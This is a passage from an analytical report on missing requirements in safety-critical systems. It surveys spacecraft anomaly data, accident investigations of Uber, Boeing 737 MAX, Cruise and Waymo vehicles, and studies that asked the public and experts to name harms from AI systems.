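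Lutz and Mikulski found it "difficult to see" how engineers could readily change the requirements process to prevent such late additions. They called the missing requirements "hard" and wrote that the understanding needed to prevent the omissions would have been costly. They still recommended thorough hazard analysis and contingency planning, because seven of the 11 cases involved rare events that such work might catch. Even a contingency plan that nobody implements before launch can help engineers write the right requirement quickly when they need it.

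The count of 11 also leaves out missing requirements whose triggering events never happened and any that destroyed the spacecraft before engineers could send new software. One of the seven, Mars Polar Lander, crashed after its software misread a signal and shut down the landing engine too early. A later NASA review, described below, classed that loss as a case of missing code that the team could reasonably have foreseen.

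### Most critical anomalies had other causes

The other 145 reports led to changes in procedures, ground software, documentation and so on. Lutz and Mikulski later counted 199 reports from the same spacecraft in *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* and found that projects most often responded by changing a procedure or a document. Better elicitation wouldn't have helped in the 17 cases where a suitable procedure already existed but operators hadn't used it, usually because it hadn't reached them.

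In another 41 cases, the project wrote a new procedure or updated an old one. Whether these count as missing requirements is partly a matter of definition. If operators must never send two streams of data at once, that is a requirement on the whole system, even if a person has to meet it instead of a program. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, identified seven critical anomalies in which a procedure met a newly discovered requirement of this kind. The share of missing requirements therefore varies a lot with how one counts:

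| What counts as a missing requirement | Cases | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requirements for the software on board | 11 | 44 reports about that software | 25% |
| The same | 11 | 189 critical reports | 6% |
| Those plus the seven met by a procedure | 18 | 189 critical reports | 10% |
| Software requirements plus every new or updated procedure | about 52 | 199 critical reports | 26% |

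Even on the broadest count, roughly three-quarters of the critical anomalies had some other cause. But new requirements kept appearing after years of expert work, even though the spacecraft's builders had every reason to look for them, since nobody can repair a probe on its way to Saturn.

### The Mars rovers before launch

Missing requirements also turn up earlier, during testing. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) examines 463 reports from testing the twin Mars Exploration Rovers. Of these, 218 led to changes in flight software, and 46 of the 218 (21 percent) revealed a missing requirement. One such requirement was that a component wait until a motor had finished its first move. Missing requirements in testing mostly came from subtle dependencies like this one, whereas after launch they came from rare events and failing hardware.

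Missing requirements seem to have kept turning up during testing. In an earlier count, which covered reports up to mid-December 2002, Lutz and Mikulski had found 35 missing requirements among 160 changes to flight software, or 22 percent. The final totals imply another 11 among the next 58, or 19 percent. The numbers are small, but a team that hoped to stop testing once new requirements stopped appearing would have had little reason to stop then.

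In another 31 rover reports, the software behaved correctly but surprised the testers. One tester expected a switched-off unit to reject the commands sent to it, but the unit carried them out when it restarted, as the specification required. Lutz and Mikulski warn that whatever surprises testers may later surprise operators. In a similar case from a spacecraft already in flight, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it.

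A requirement can emerge late on one project even though people on another have known it for years. Lutz and Mikulski mention a testing report that referred to the "rediscovery" of requirements knowledge. Operators who filed reports during flight also noted when the same misunderstanding could happen on future spacecraft, but Lutz and Mikulski considered it an open problem how to store such warnings so that later projects would find them.

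### Sixty years of software failures

Prokop's later NASA study, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, analyses 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 from a wider range of systems, nearly all involving spacecraft, rockets or aircraft. She and two NASA teams judged whether extra code could have prevented each incident and whether the developers could reasonably have known about the problem in advance. They counted missing requirements among the problems that extra code could have prevented.

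Extra code could have prevented 22 of the 55 incidents, or 40 percent. In nine of the 22, the teams judged that the developers could not reasonably have known that it was needed. The other 13 include a 2007 incident in which the computers on F-22 fighters crashed as the planes crossed the International Date Line on their first overseas deployment. The date line was well known, but the software had no code to handle it.

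Prokop calls the judgements subjective and notes that, with unlimited resources, developers could arguably have known about all 55 problems. The figure of nine may also be too high. It includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software responded to a faulty sensor, and one of the first questions in a hazard analysis is what happens if a sensor is wrong. The collection can't show how common missing requirements are in ordinary projects, because the teams picked incidents in which software had already behaved unexpectedly. It does suggest that even in well-known failures, developers could have found most of the missing requirements beforehand.

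Prokop thinks requirements are usually not nearly detailed enough to prevent many of these errors, and that more detailed ones could expose some of them. But she leaves open whether someone should have written a requirement about the date line or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the error. In general, she advises reserving some testing for unusual conditions and random inputs, because tests based on the requirements check only the code that exists.

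### What practitioners report

Few companies keep records as good as JPL's, so researchers have asked practitioners instead. The largest effort is NaPiRE, a series of international surveys. The 2014–15 round, reported in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), received complete answers from 228 companies in ten countries. Each respondent chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21.

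The most common problem was "Incomplete and / or hidden requirements", reported by 109 respondents (48 percent), 43 of whom called it a major cause of project failure. Poor communication with the customer came second with 93 respondents, but slightly more of them, 45, blamed it for project failure. Respondents who reported changing goals and requirements were the most likely of the three groups to link their problem to failure (39 of 76). Incomplete requirements were among the top three problems whatever the company's size and whether it planned everything in advance or worked in short cycles, though one of the company groups contained only four companies.

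Respondents most often blamed incomplete requirements on the weak qualifications and inexperience of the people gathering them. Each accounted for about 9 percent of the 91 causes given, ahead of time pressure (5 percent) and missing checks for completeness (4 percent). *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues, 2016) looked more closely at the answers from Austria and Brazil, where respondents also mentioned poor knowledge of the subject and unclear business needs. The remedies were mostly familiar, such as checklists, prototypes and having testers review the requirements.

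The respondents' emphasis on inexperience is hard to reconcile with the recycling plant interview experiments, where analysts with five or more years' experience missed nearly the same things as beginners. Those experiments included few experienced analysts, so the respondents may be right. But they may also have been judging other people's work, since of the 71 Brazilians who gave their job, 32 were project managers and only two were requirements engineers.

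Surveys of this kind measure what people think went wrong. Méndez Fernández and colleagues had one respondent per company, or per business unit in some large ones, and the 48 percent figure is the share of respondents who put the problem in their top five. Nobody counted missing requirements in a sample of projects, so the figure doesn't show how many were missed. The researchers supplied the list of problems, which may have encouraged respondents to name ones they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Respondents also couldn't report missing requirements that their company hadn't yet noticed. "Failure" in the survey means the failure of a project, often through delays and rework, so the results aren't direct evidence about accidents.

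Requirements can also appear late because the customer's needs have changed or because nobody asked earlier. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (Palomares, Franch and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies, who described unstable requirements as a main challenge. It also cites a survey of 374 people at 237 Chinese companies, in which Elahi and colleagues found that teams often didn't elicit security requirements explicitly at the start and mostly considered them while writing the software.

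### A machine-learning project in Brazil

In machine learning projects, requirements also emerge late because developers often don't know what a model can do with their data until they have trained one. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) followed the requirements of one such project over 15 months. The team was building software to sort by theme the more than 60,000 citizen proposals on the Brazilian government's online participation platform. The researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from 43 project documents and pieces of code, then interviewed six people involved.

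Only 40 percent of the 95 requirements had ever been formally recorded, and most emerged after modelling had begun. The most important one concerned the themes. At first, the software grouped similar proposals without a fixed list of themes. When the team asked for a list, someone suggested a vocabulary that the federal administration already used. The team tried it as a point of comparison, and it gradually became the standard for judging the results.

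The vocabulary already existed, so officials could have named it on the first day, but there was no requirement for an interviewer to find until someone decided to use it. Similarly, people judged the results by technical measures, expert opinion and political considerations, but never agreed on an accuracy threshold that the classifier had to reach. Interviews can't elicit a threshold that nobody has chosen, although an interviewer can point out that someone needs to choose one.

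This is a single project that was not safety-critical. The first author worked on it and conducted the interviews, which took place months after the events. Ferreira and colleagues also defined a requirement broadly, as any condition the software had to meet to be accepted, integrated or used. By that definition, few projects of any kind would have all their requirements written down.

The reconstruction may also have gaps. Ferreira and colleagues coded the interviews with 23 topics from earlier research on machine-learning requirements. They never used two of these topics, one of which was discrimination and bias. The interview guide had no separate theme for it, so interviewees may not have thought to mention it. Yet the official vocabulary was far from the language citizens use, and a classifier built on it could easily work less well for people who write least like officials.

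## Accident investigations of control systems, aircraft and automated vehicles

In 1995 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published an analysis of 34 incidents in which industrial control systems had gone wrong. The failures had crushed, trapped and maimed people, released gas, spilled acid and made a drilling rig list. The analysts decided at which stage of each system's life the primary cause had arisen. FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of incidents:

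| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

Inadequate specification is by far the largest group, and specifications depend on elicitation. The analysts held that most of the defects could have been anticipated with a systematic approach. The regulator, HSE, left the analysis unchanged in the second edition of *Out of control* (2003) and described the case studies as showing "that obvious defects could have been prevented".

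A regulator with no product to defend examined real injuries and concluded that straightforward precautions would have prevented them. This is the strongest evidence against the view that missing requirements are unknowable. The spacecraft reports and NASA's review of aerospace software failures are also evidence against it, since most of the missing requirements in those cases looked derivable.

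With only 34 incidents, the true share of specification failures could be anywhere from about 29 to 61 percent, even if the sample were random. It probably wasn't, because HSE published the booklet to raise awareness of avoidable failures, and an incident that nobody could have foreseen would have been a poor choice for that purpose. The systems also date from before 1995, and the analysts knew the outcome of each incident. "Inadequate specification" may include requirements recorded wrongly or vaguely, as well as missing ones.

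Even if engineers could have anticipated every one of these defects, a team might still be unable to write a complete list. Suppose a system has 200 hazards and a very good team has a 95 percent chance of anticipating each one, independently of the others. The team could anticipate any of the hazards, but it will miss ten on average. Its chance of finding all 200 is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500.

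HSE's percentages also don't show who knew about each defect beforehand. Longer investigations of single accidents sometimes do.

### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

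The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software predicted an object's path partly from a goal typical for that kind of object, such as staying in lane for a vehicle. It gave no goal to pedestrians who weren't near a crosswalk. It could still predict from such a person's earlier movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as one. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and ignored her earlier positions each time it switched.

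The software requirements did not include allowing for people crossing the road anywhere, although plenty of people at Uber knew that pedestrians do this. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operators behind the wheel told NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber even trained the operators for this with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. An interviewer who asked any of them what pedestrians do in Tempe would probably have heard about the hazard within minutes.

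That requirement might not have saved her on its own, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The operators couldn't have told an interviewer that the software stopped using an object's earlier positions when it changed the object's label. Engineers could have found that hazard in the design by asking what happens when a label is wrong. Uber corrected both faults after the crash. In a simulation with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the collision.

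Uber's plan for dangers that the software couldn't handle was for the operator to brake. This relied on the domain assumption that the operator would be watching the road. Uber had reason to doubt this, since between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

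A hazard log with the entry "pedestrian crosses away from crosswalk: operator brakes" would have looked complete, even though it assumed that the operator would brake. An expert on how people monitor automation could have questioned that assumption, because researchers had shown since the early 1990s that people monitor reliable automation badly.

### A listed hazard and an untested assumption

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

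According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had considered the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't, including at full strength. It rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, counter it with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure.

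Boeing did consult pilots about this in a flight simulator, but the engineers reproduced only the movement that MCAS would cause, without the failed sensor behind it. In the real flights, the bad sensor also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to identify several problems at once instead of the one that pilots faced in the simulator.

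The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air plane's previous flight. That crew eventually switched off the electric motor that was moving the tail and landed safely, though the NTSB thinks even their response didn't match Boeing's assumptions. The crew on the next day's flight countered more than 20 nose-down commands in six minutes before losing control.

Aviation experts had known about this problem for years. In 1996, researchers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, wrote that the variety of alerts after a major failure could make it hard for a crew to pick out the primary one. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry called for better ways to check assumptions about how pilots respond to failures. French investigators found that the crew of an Air France flight that crashed in 2009 couldn't work out the problem from a succession of failure messages.

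Consulting more pilots in the same simulator would probably not have helped, because they could respond only to what they saw. A specialist in human error might have asked what else would be happening in the cockpit. The general problem was already known but was missing from the analysis. Engineers could have worked out the particular combination of alerts by tracing the effects of one bad sensor through the aircraft.

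The FAA's guidance allowed manufacturers to make these assumptions, and Boeing told the NTSB that it used them for all its models. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it had pilots assess the hazards again in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same. A list of hazards can therefore go through many careful reviews without anyone testing an assumption it rests on.

### A person under the car

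In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

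The software had wrongly registered a side impact. After a minor knock from the side, it's often sensible to pull off the road, and the industry calls the resulting safe stop a "minimal risk condition". The missing requirement was that after a collision the car must not move until the position of everyone nearby is known. Koopman thinks a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the pedestrian, and could see and hear what had happened.

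Most drivers know this requirement but have never put it into words. The engineering consultants Cruise hired wrote that an attentive human "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Firefighters and paramedics would also have known it, and the emergency crew's first request to the remote staff was to keep the car where it was.

It is less certain that consultation would have revealed this requirement. Before the accident, the city had complained largely about Cruise cars that obstructed traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests that pressure over stranded cars may have encouraged Cruise to make them move off quickly. If so, the company had listened to its stakeholders and derived a requirement that conflicted with one nobody had mentioned. Asking the same officials when a car should *not* clear the road might have exposed the conflict.

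This miss was probably derivable but not derived, since a team could have applied a guide word such as "when not required" to the pullover. It is not publicly known whether Cruise had the hazard in its log. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, covers what the company told officials after the accident. The firm left the safety of the cars to people with engineering expertise. If the hazard was in the log, it was listed but not acted on, like the penicillin allergy.

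### A rule that every driver learns

All 50 US states require drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road without a median (Education Week, 2026). On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation the next month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

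Texas officials then reported at least 19 similar cases since the start of the school year. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, though it had already updated their software by 17 November (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*, 2025). NHTSA's recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers software released from 20 August until the corrected version of 5 November. This suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse, so a car that met a requirement before an update may need to be checked against it again afterwards.

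The update didn't solve the problem. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles did the same. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the fix was fully in place.

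Nobody needed to elicit this requirement, because it is in the law and Waymo's engineers had evidently programmed the car to treat such buses as a special case. Consultation could have helped with the details, because states differ on whether drivers must stop on four-lane roads. The case comes closest to the class of requirements that were listed but not acted on, although Waymo did act and the problem continued. In the January incident, the failed assumption was that the remote worker would answer correctly. An analyst could have found this assumption by asking what would happen if the answer was wrong.

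*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two more recalls over familiar hazards. Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. The freeway problem wasn't new to Waymo either. In June, NHTSA (2026) had acknowledged a recall of 3,871 Waymo driving systems over closed construction zones, and another 11 incidents with closed lanes followed between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo has stopped using freeways for now.

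Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure helps in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may justify keeping the cars on the road. But it has little bearing on whether Waymo's requirements are complete, because a car can crash less often than people do and still handle school buses badly.

### Why accidents look foreseeable afterwards

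Someone could have known about each of these four hazards. But people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

An investigator traces one chain of events back from an accident, but an analyst working beforehand faces every possible chain, such as the many combinations of failures on a spacecraft. Suppose a robotaxi team lists 5,000 strange situations and has time to study 100 in depth. If the team can't tell which one will later hurt someone, it has a 2 percent chance of choosing that one to study. After the accident, a reviewer may find the situation on the list and wonder how anyone could have ignored it.

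How foreseeable a hazard seems also depends on how people describe it. Cruise staff used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have kept track of the pedestrian, and the chief executive called the accident an "edge case". They were thinking of the exact sequence, in which one car throws a person into the path of another, and hardly anyone would have predicted that. But a person can end up under a car in many ways, and a rule against moving until everyone's position is clear covers all of them. Koopman warns developers not to let their sense of which scenarios are reasonable override methodical safety engineering.

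Evidence from before an accident is the best protection against hindsight bias. Uber's training with dummies, the 1996 study of cockpit alerts and the school bus laws all existed before anything went wrong. Koopman's account of the Cruise accident cites no earlier document that mentions a person trapped under a car, so that case's classification is the least certain of the four.

Even evidence that predates an accident can mislead, because investigators search the archives already knowing what to look for. The 1996 study proves that someone knew confusing alerts were a problem, but the warning may not have stood out at the time. Aviation researchers had published many others, and most were never followed by a similar crash.

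Experts can also reach different verdicts on the same accident. The NASA review of aerospace failures classed the 737 MAX crashes as failures where developers could not reasonably have known that extra code was needed. The NTSB, which examined the assumptions about pilots, pointed to research and accidents going back more than 20 years. The two judgements concern slightly different things, but someone who read only one could misjudge how avoidable the crashes were.

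The purpose of an investigation can also affect its conclusions. The NTSB investigates to recommend improvements, and it can recommend little if it decides nobody could have known. HSE's guide for employers, *Investigating accidents and incidents*, describes root causes as "generally management, planning or organisational failings". An investigator who follows this advice will tend to stop on finding something a person could have done better. Companies have the opposite incentive. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports on the Cruise accident were written to show the company in the best possible light.

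### The misses that never reach an investigator

Investigators mostly see the missing requirements that led to harm or caught someone's attention. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation because of a single media report of an incident that involved no crash or injury. It noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that earlier incidents were likely. The Austin cases came to light partly because the city's school buses have cameras that film passing cars, and few other hazards are recorded this way.

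This selection can make missing requirements look more foreseeable than they are. Suppose engineers have missed 100 hazards. Twenty arise in common situations that they should have foreseen, and each has a 50 percent chance of causing an accident that someone investigates. The other 80 arise only in rare situations that no reasonable team would have considered, and each has a 2 percent chance. Investigators will see an average of 10 common hazards and 1.6 rare ones. They will conclude that about 86 percent of the missed hazards were foreseeable, although only 20 percent were.

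Accident data are also biased against elicitation, because when a team lists a hazard and controls it, no accident happens and nobody investigates. The 44 percent would be the same whether HSE's 15 specification failures came from 100 control systems or 100,000, so it shows where failures began but not how often specifications are good enough.

Unknowable hazards may be especially hard for investigators to find. In each of these cases, someone could see that a particular machine had hurt or endangered people. But if the prescription assistant favoured two drugs whose interaction nobody had reported, a few more patients might die each year of what looked like their original illness. No one would have reason to investigate until the pattern became visible. The scarcity of unknowable hazards in accident reports is therefore only weak evidence that such hazards are rare.

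## Studies that asked people to name the hazards of AI systems

Unlike Uber's test drivers, who knew about jaywalkers from experience, people consulted about a new AI system may have no experience of it. To find out what they can still foresee, researchers have asked members of the public, professionals and AI experts how AI could cause harm.

Without a reference list of harms, these studies can't measure recall, but they can show what people name and where groups differ.

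### Harms that people imagined for themselves

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 paid participants in the United States, recruited through the website Prolific. The survey described two fictional AI systems, one much like the chatbots of the time and a far more capable one from five to ten years in the future. Participants thought of tasks for both and picked the task they expected AI to change most. They then described how people could be harmed if someone misused the AI for that task, and if the AI did the task badly.

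| Harm | Share of people who named it for misuse | Share who named it for poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss, including lost jobs | 16.3% | 20.7% |
| Physical harm | 12.9% | 23.7% |
| Manipulation | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Mental harm | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Loss of privacy or data security | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| Distrust of institutions | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Human extinction | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| Environmental harm | 1.4% | 1.7% |

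The hazards people named depended heavily on the question. About 38 people mentioned manipulation when they considered misuse, but only three did when they considered poor performance. A survey that asked only about poor performance would have made manipulation look like a fringe concern. The small percentages are approximate, because GPT-4 sorted three-quarters of the answers and agreed only moderately to substantially with the human coders.

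Mun and colleagues compared the lay participants' answers with a taxonomy that Irene Solaiman and others had developed through workshops with experts. The themes partly overlapped, but the lay participants also named stalled progress and distrust of institutions, while the experts paid more attention to environmental harm and to the workers who prepare training data. The comparison is loose because each participant wrote about one task, while the experts wrote about generative AI in general.

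Only four of the 295 respondents mentioned environmental harm from misuse. About two in three panels of 30 people drawn at random from the same population would not mention it at all. Most consultations are closer in size to such a panel than to the full survey.

Some answers were also too vague for an engineer to turn into testable requirements. About one in ten participants described harm from poor performance in general terms, and about one in twenty did so for misuse, with answers such as "More people would be hurt". Because participants chose their own tasks, from medical research to meal planning, their answers don't form a list of hazards for any one system.

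### Three groups and one subject

In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked people in the European Union to write a short story about how generative AI could harm the news environment within five years. They kept 119 stories after removing those that were off topic or that a chatbot had probably written. The writers were news consumers, content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and technology developers.

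The researchers sorted the harms in the stories into specific types and marked which groups had mentioned each one. Their table contains 50 types.

| Group | Writers | Types of harm named, out of 50 | Types that no other group named |
|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 35 | 33 | 11 |
| Content creators | 41 | 26 | 4 |
| Technology developers | 43 | 30 | 5 |

Nine types of hazard, including job losses, fake news and political polarisation, appeared on all three groups' lists. The developers named 60 percent of the types on the combined list and missed 20, among them mental harm, addiction and breach of copyright. The news consumers named the most types, although they were the smallest group and had the least professional knowledge of the subject.

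Some of the differences between the groups are probably due to chance, so this is weaker evidence for asking different kinds of people than it looks. Suppose 2 percent of the people in every group would think of a certain harm. In a group of 40, the chance that at least one person mentions it is about 55 percent. With three such groups, the harm will appear on exactly one group's list about a third of the time, even though the groups think alike. Comparing the results with those from three randomly mixed groups would have shown how much of the difference came from people's roles.

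The number of shared harms also depends on how the harms are sorted. The table has separate entries for "hacking", which only developers named, and "cybersecurity", which only news consumers named. Merging them would produce one shared harm.

The oddest result is that only the news consumers raised copyright, although content creators stand to lose the most if AI companies use their work without permission. This may also be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that people will mention a hazard just because it affects them.

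The groups were also broad. The study counted anyone on Prolific who worked in information technology as a "technology developer", so it can't show what engineers who build AI for newsrooms would have missed. Most participants were white and well educated.

The researchers also offered a bonus for the best stories and told people to make them believable, plausible, creative and specific. This probably made the stories more useful to policymakers, but it may also have discouraged people from writing about strange sequences of events, like the one in the Cruise accident.

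### When the list comes first

In other studies, people judge harms that the researchers supply. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, wrote short scenarios about biased AI in disease diagnosis and hiring. The bias might come, for example, from training data with too few patients of a certain kind. Participants and a language model used an existing taxonomy of harms to judge which ones could affect people in different roles. Their judgements depended on the setting and the role as well as the type of bias, so a hospital couldn't simply reuse an analysis of hiring software.

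*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much larger exercise, a Delphi study (a method for collecting and comparing expert judgements) with 272 international experts. Each expert chose the three risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8 percent of the experts, followed by concentration of power at 23.5 percent. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5 percent, so even the most common choice was picked only about twice as often as expected by chance.

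The ranking also changed with the question. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but 20th when experts rated the severity of risks in their own field. A company that asks experts which hazards to study first could therefore get quite different advice depending on whom it asks and how.

Both exercises can help a team set priorities among known harms, but rating a list can't reveal hazards that are missing from it. So if a developer says it consulted 272 experts, it matters a lot whether they wrote the list or only ranked it.

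### Seventy-four lists in one database

The MIT AI Risk Repository is the largest collection of published AI risks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). Its March 2026 version has 1,725 entries from 74 taxonomies and other frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm and lack of robustness.

The frameworks cover between one and 20 of the 24 subdomains, with an average of eight. Only 3 percent of them deal with the welfare of AI systems, and 7 percent with risks from several AI systems interacting. An organisation that uses a single published framework as its list of hazards will therefore probably leave out most of the subjects that other researchers have written about.

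Some of these frameworks were meant to cover only language models, for instance, so an average of eight out of 24 doesn't mean that the frameworks' writers overlooked the other 16.

Pooling the lists fills many of these gaps, but it doesn't produce a full list of hazards. Slattery and colleagues left out frameworks that cover a single sector, location or category of risk, and those not written in English. This was reasonable for a general reference, and they advise people with a narrow focus, such as medical diagnostics, to consider specialised taxonomies. But one would expect to find a hazard like weights in the wrong unit in a list made for hospital software, which these criteria would exclude.

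The entries are also mostly categories. The prescription assistant's error with pounds and kilograms would fit under "lack of capability or robustness", but a team could mark that subdomain as addressed without learning that parents on the children's ward give weights in pounds. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and say organisations can show due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. Such documentation would support a claim of relative completeness, with the 24 subdomains as the model.

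According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the MIT AI Risk Repository began in August 2024 with about 770 entries from 43 frameworks, and nine frameworks added in December 2025 contributed about 200 more. That is about 18 entries per framework at the start and 22 in the latest batch. Because an entry can give a new name to a risk already in the database, these figures don't show how quickly researchers are finding new risks.

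The writers of these lists may also share blind spots. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, acknowledges that existing taxonomies probably over-represent the perspectives of AI developers. Combining 74 lists helps less if many of their writers had similar jobs and read the same papers.

### What people write about on Reddit

One way to check the experts' lists is to compare them with the harms people describe without being asked. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model flagged 575,000 as being about harms from AI, then grouped their subjects into 12 categories and 47 narrower types without being given any existing taxonomy.

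The resulting list fully covers 13 of the repository's 24 subdomains, partly covers eight, and misses three, including AI welfare and the concentration of power. It covers cyberattacks but doesn't explicitly mention weapons. Reddit users write mainly about their own lives, so they are a poor source of information about slow changes to society or disasters that haven't happened.

They did describe some harms that Rowe and colleagues couldn't find in the MIT taxonomy. Delivery drivers complained about unpredictable pay algorithms, and employees about tools that their companies had adopted too early. Other people grieved when a company discontinued or changed the AI companion they had been talking to.

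The grief shows that the requirements a developer writes can depend on how specifically a hazard is described. The MIT taxonomy includes emotional dependence on AI, which arguably covers the grief, but a developer who reads only that category might just add a warning about heavy use. Reading about the grief itself might lead the developer to give people notice before retiring a companion.

An analyst could also have derived this hazard by applying the guide word "no" to the companion, which would have required asking what happens to its users when it is no longer there.

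Reddit is not a substitute for consultation, partly because its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The researchers checked 50 of the flagged posts and found that about 15 weren't about AI harms, and 45 percent of the whole collection included ordinary frustration with a product. The method also favours common complaints. The model reduced the posts to 43,000 topics but built the final list from only the 20,000 most frequent. A rare hazard that one person had noticed could easily have been among the other 23,000.

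### Why ask the people affected

The main argument for participation is that affected people know things that developers don't. Uber's test drivers and the delivery drivers who study their pay from week to week are real examples, while the night nurses who knew about weights in pounds are an invented one. Tantalaki and colleagues add that experts' judgement is biased too, which can narrow the range of harms under discussion.

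Affected people also have the most at stake. *AI Harmonics* (2025) sorted recorded AI incidents by who was harmed. Users and vulnerable groups suffered the most, while investors hardly appeared. Vulnerable groups were physically harmed in 22 incidents and users in 14.

The second argument is about legitimacy. If a hospital decides that one serious injury per 100,000 prescriptions is acceptable, the patients who may suffer that injury arguably deserve a say in the decision, even if they can't name any hazard the engineers missed.

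After describing how their chosen application could hurt people, 83 percent of participants in a survey by Mun and colleagues still thought someone should develop it. Their answers depended most on how much harm they expected from *not* developing it. A list of hazards can't replace talking to people about the application, because it doesn't usually include this information, which matters for deciding whether a risk is worth taking.

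People can be consulted to find hazards or to make a decision legitimate, and the two purposes call for different kinds of consultation. Only one person needs to mention a hazard for it to be found, so a team looking for hazards should consult people who know different things, including night-shift staff. To make a decision legitimate, the participants should represent everyone affected, so patients count even if they have nothing new to report. A consultation can achieve one purpose without the other. For example, wide public support for a system doesn't make its list of hazards more complete.

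### Objections to consultation

Critics point out that the people who take part are seldom those most at risk. Mun and colleagues recruited English speakers who were comfortable with online surveys, and acknowledge that this leaves out people with little access to technology. According to *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), organisations often can't assemble representative groups of users, regulators and marginalised people, which is one reason some researchers simulate such groups with language models.

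This objection is less serious than it looks, because finding hazards doesn't require a representative sample. But a team still has to work out who might know something useful, and it can't invite a group it hasn't thought of. The hospital's engineers interviewed only the day shift because it hadn't occurred to them that nights were different.

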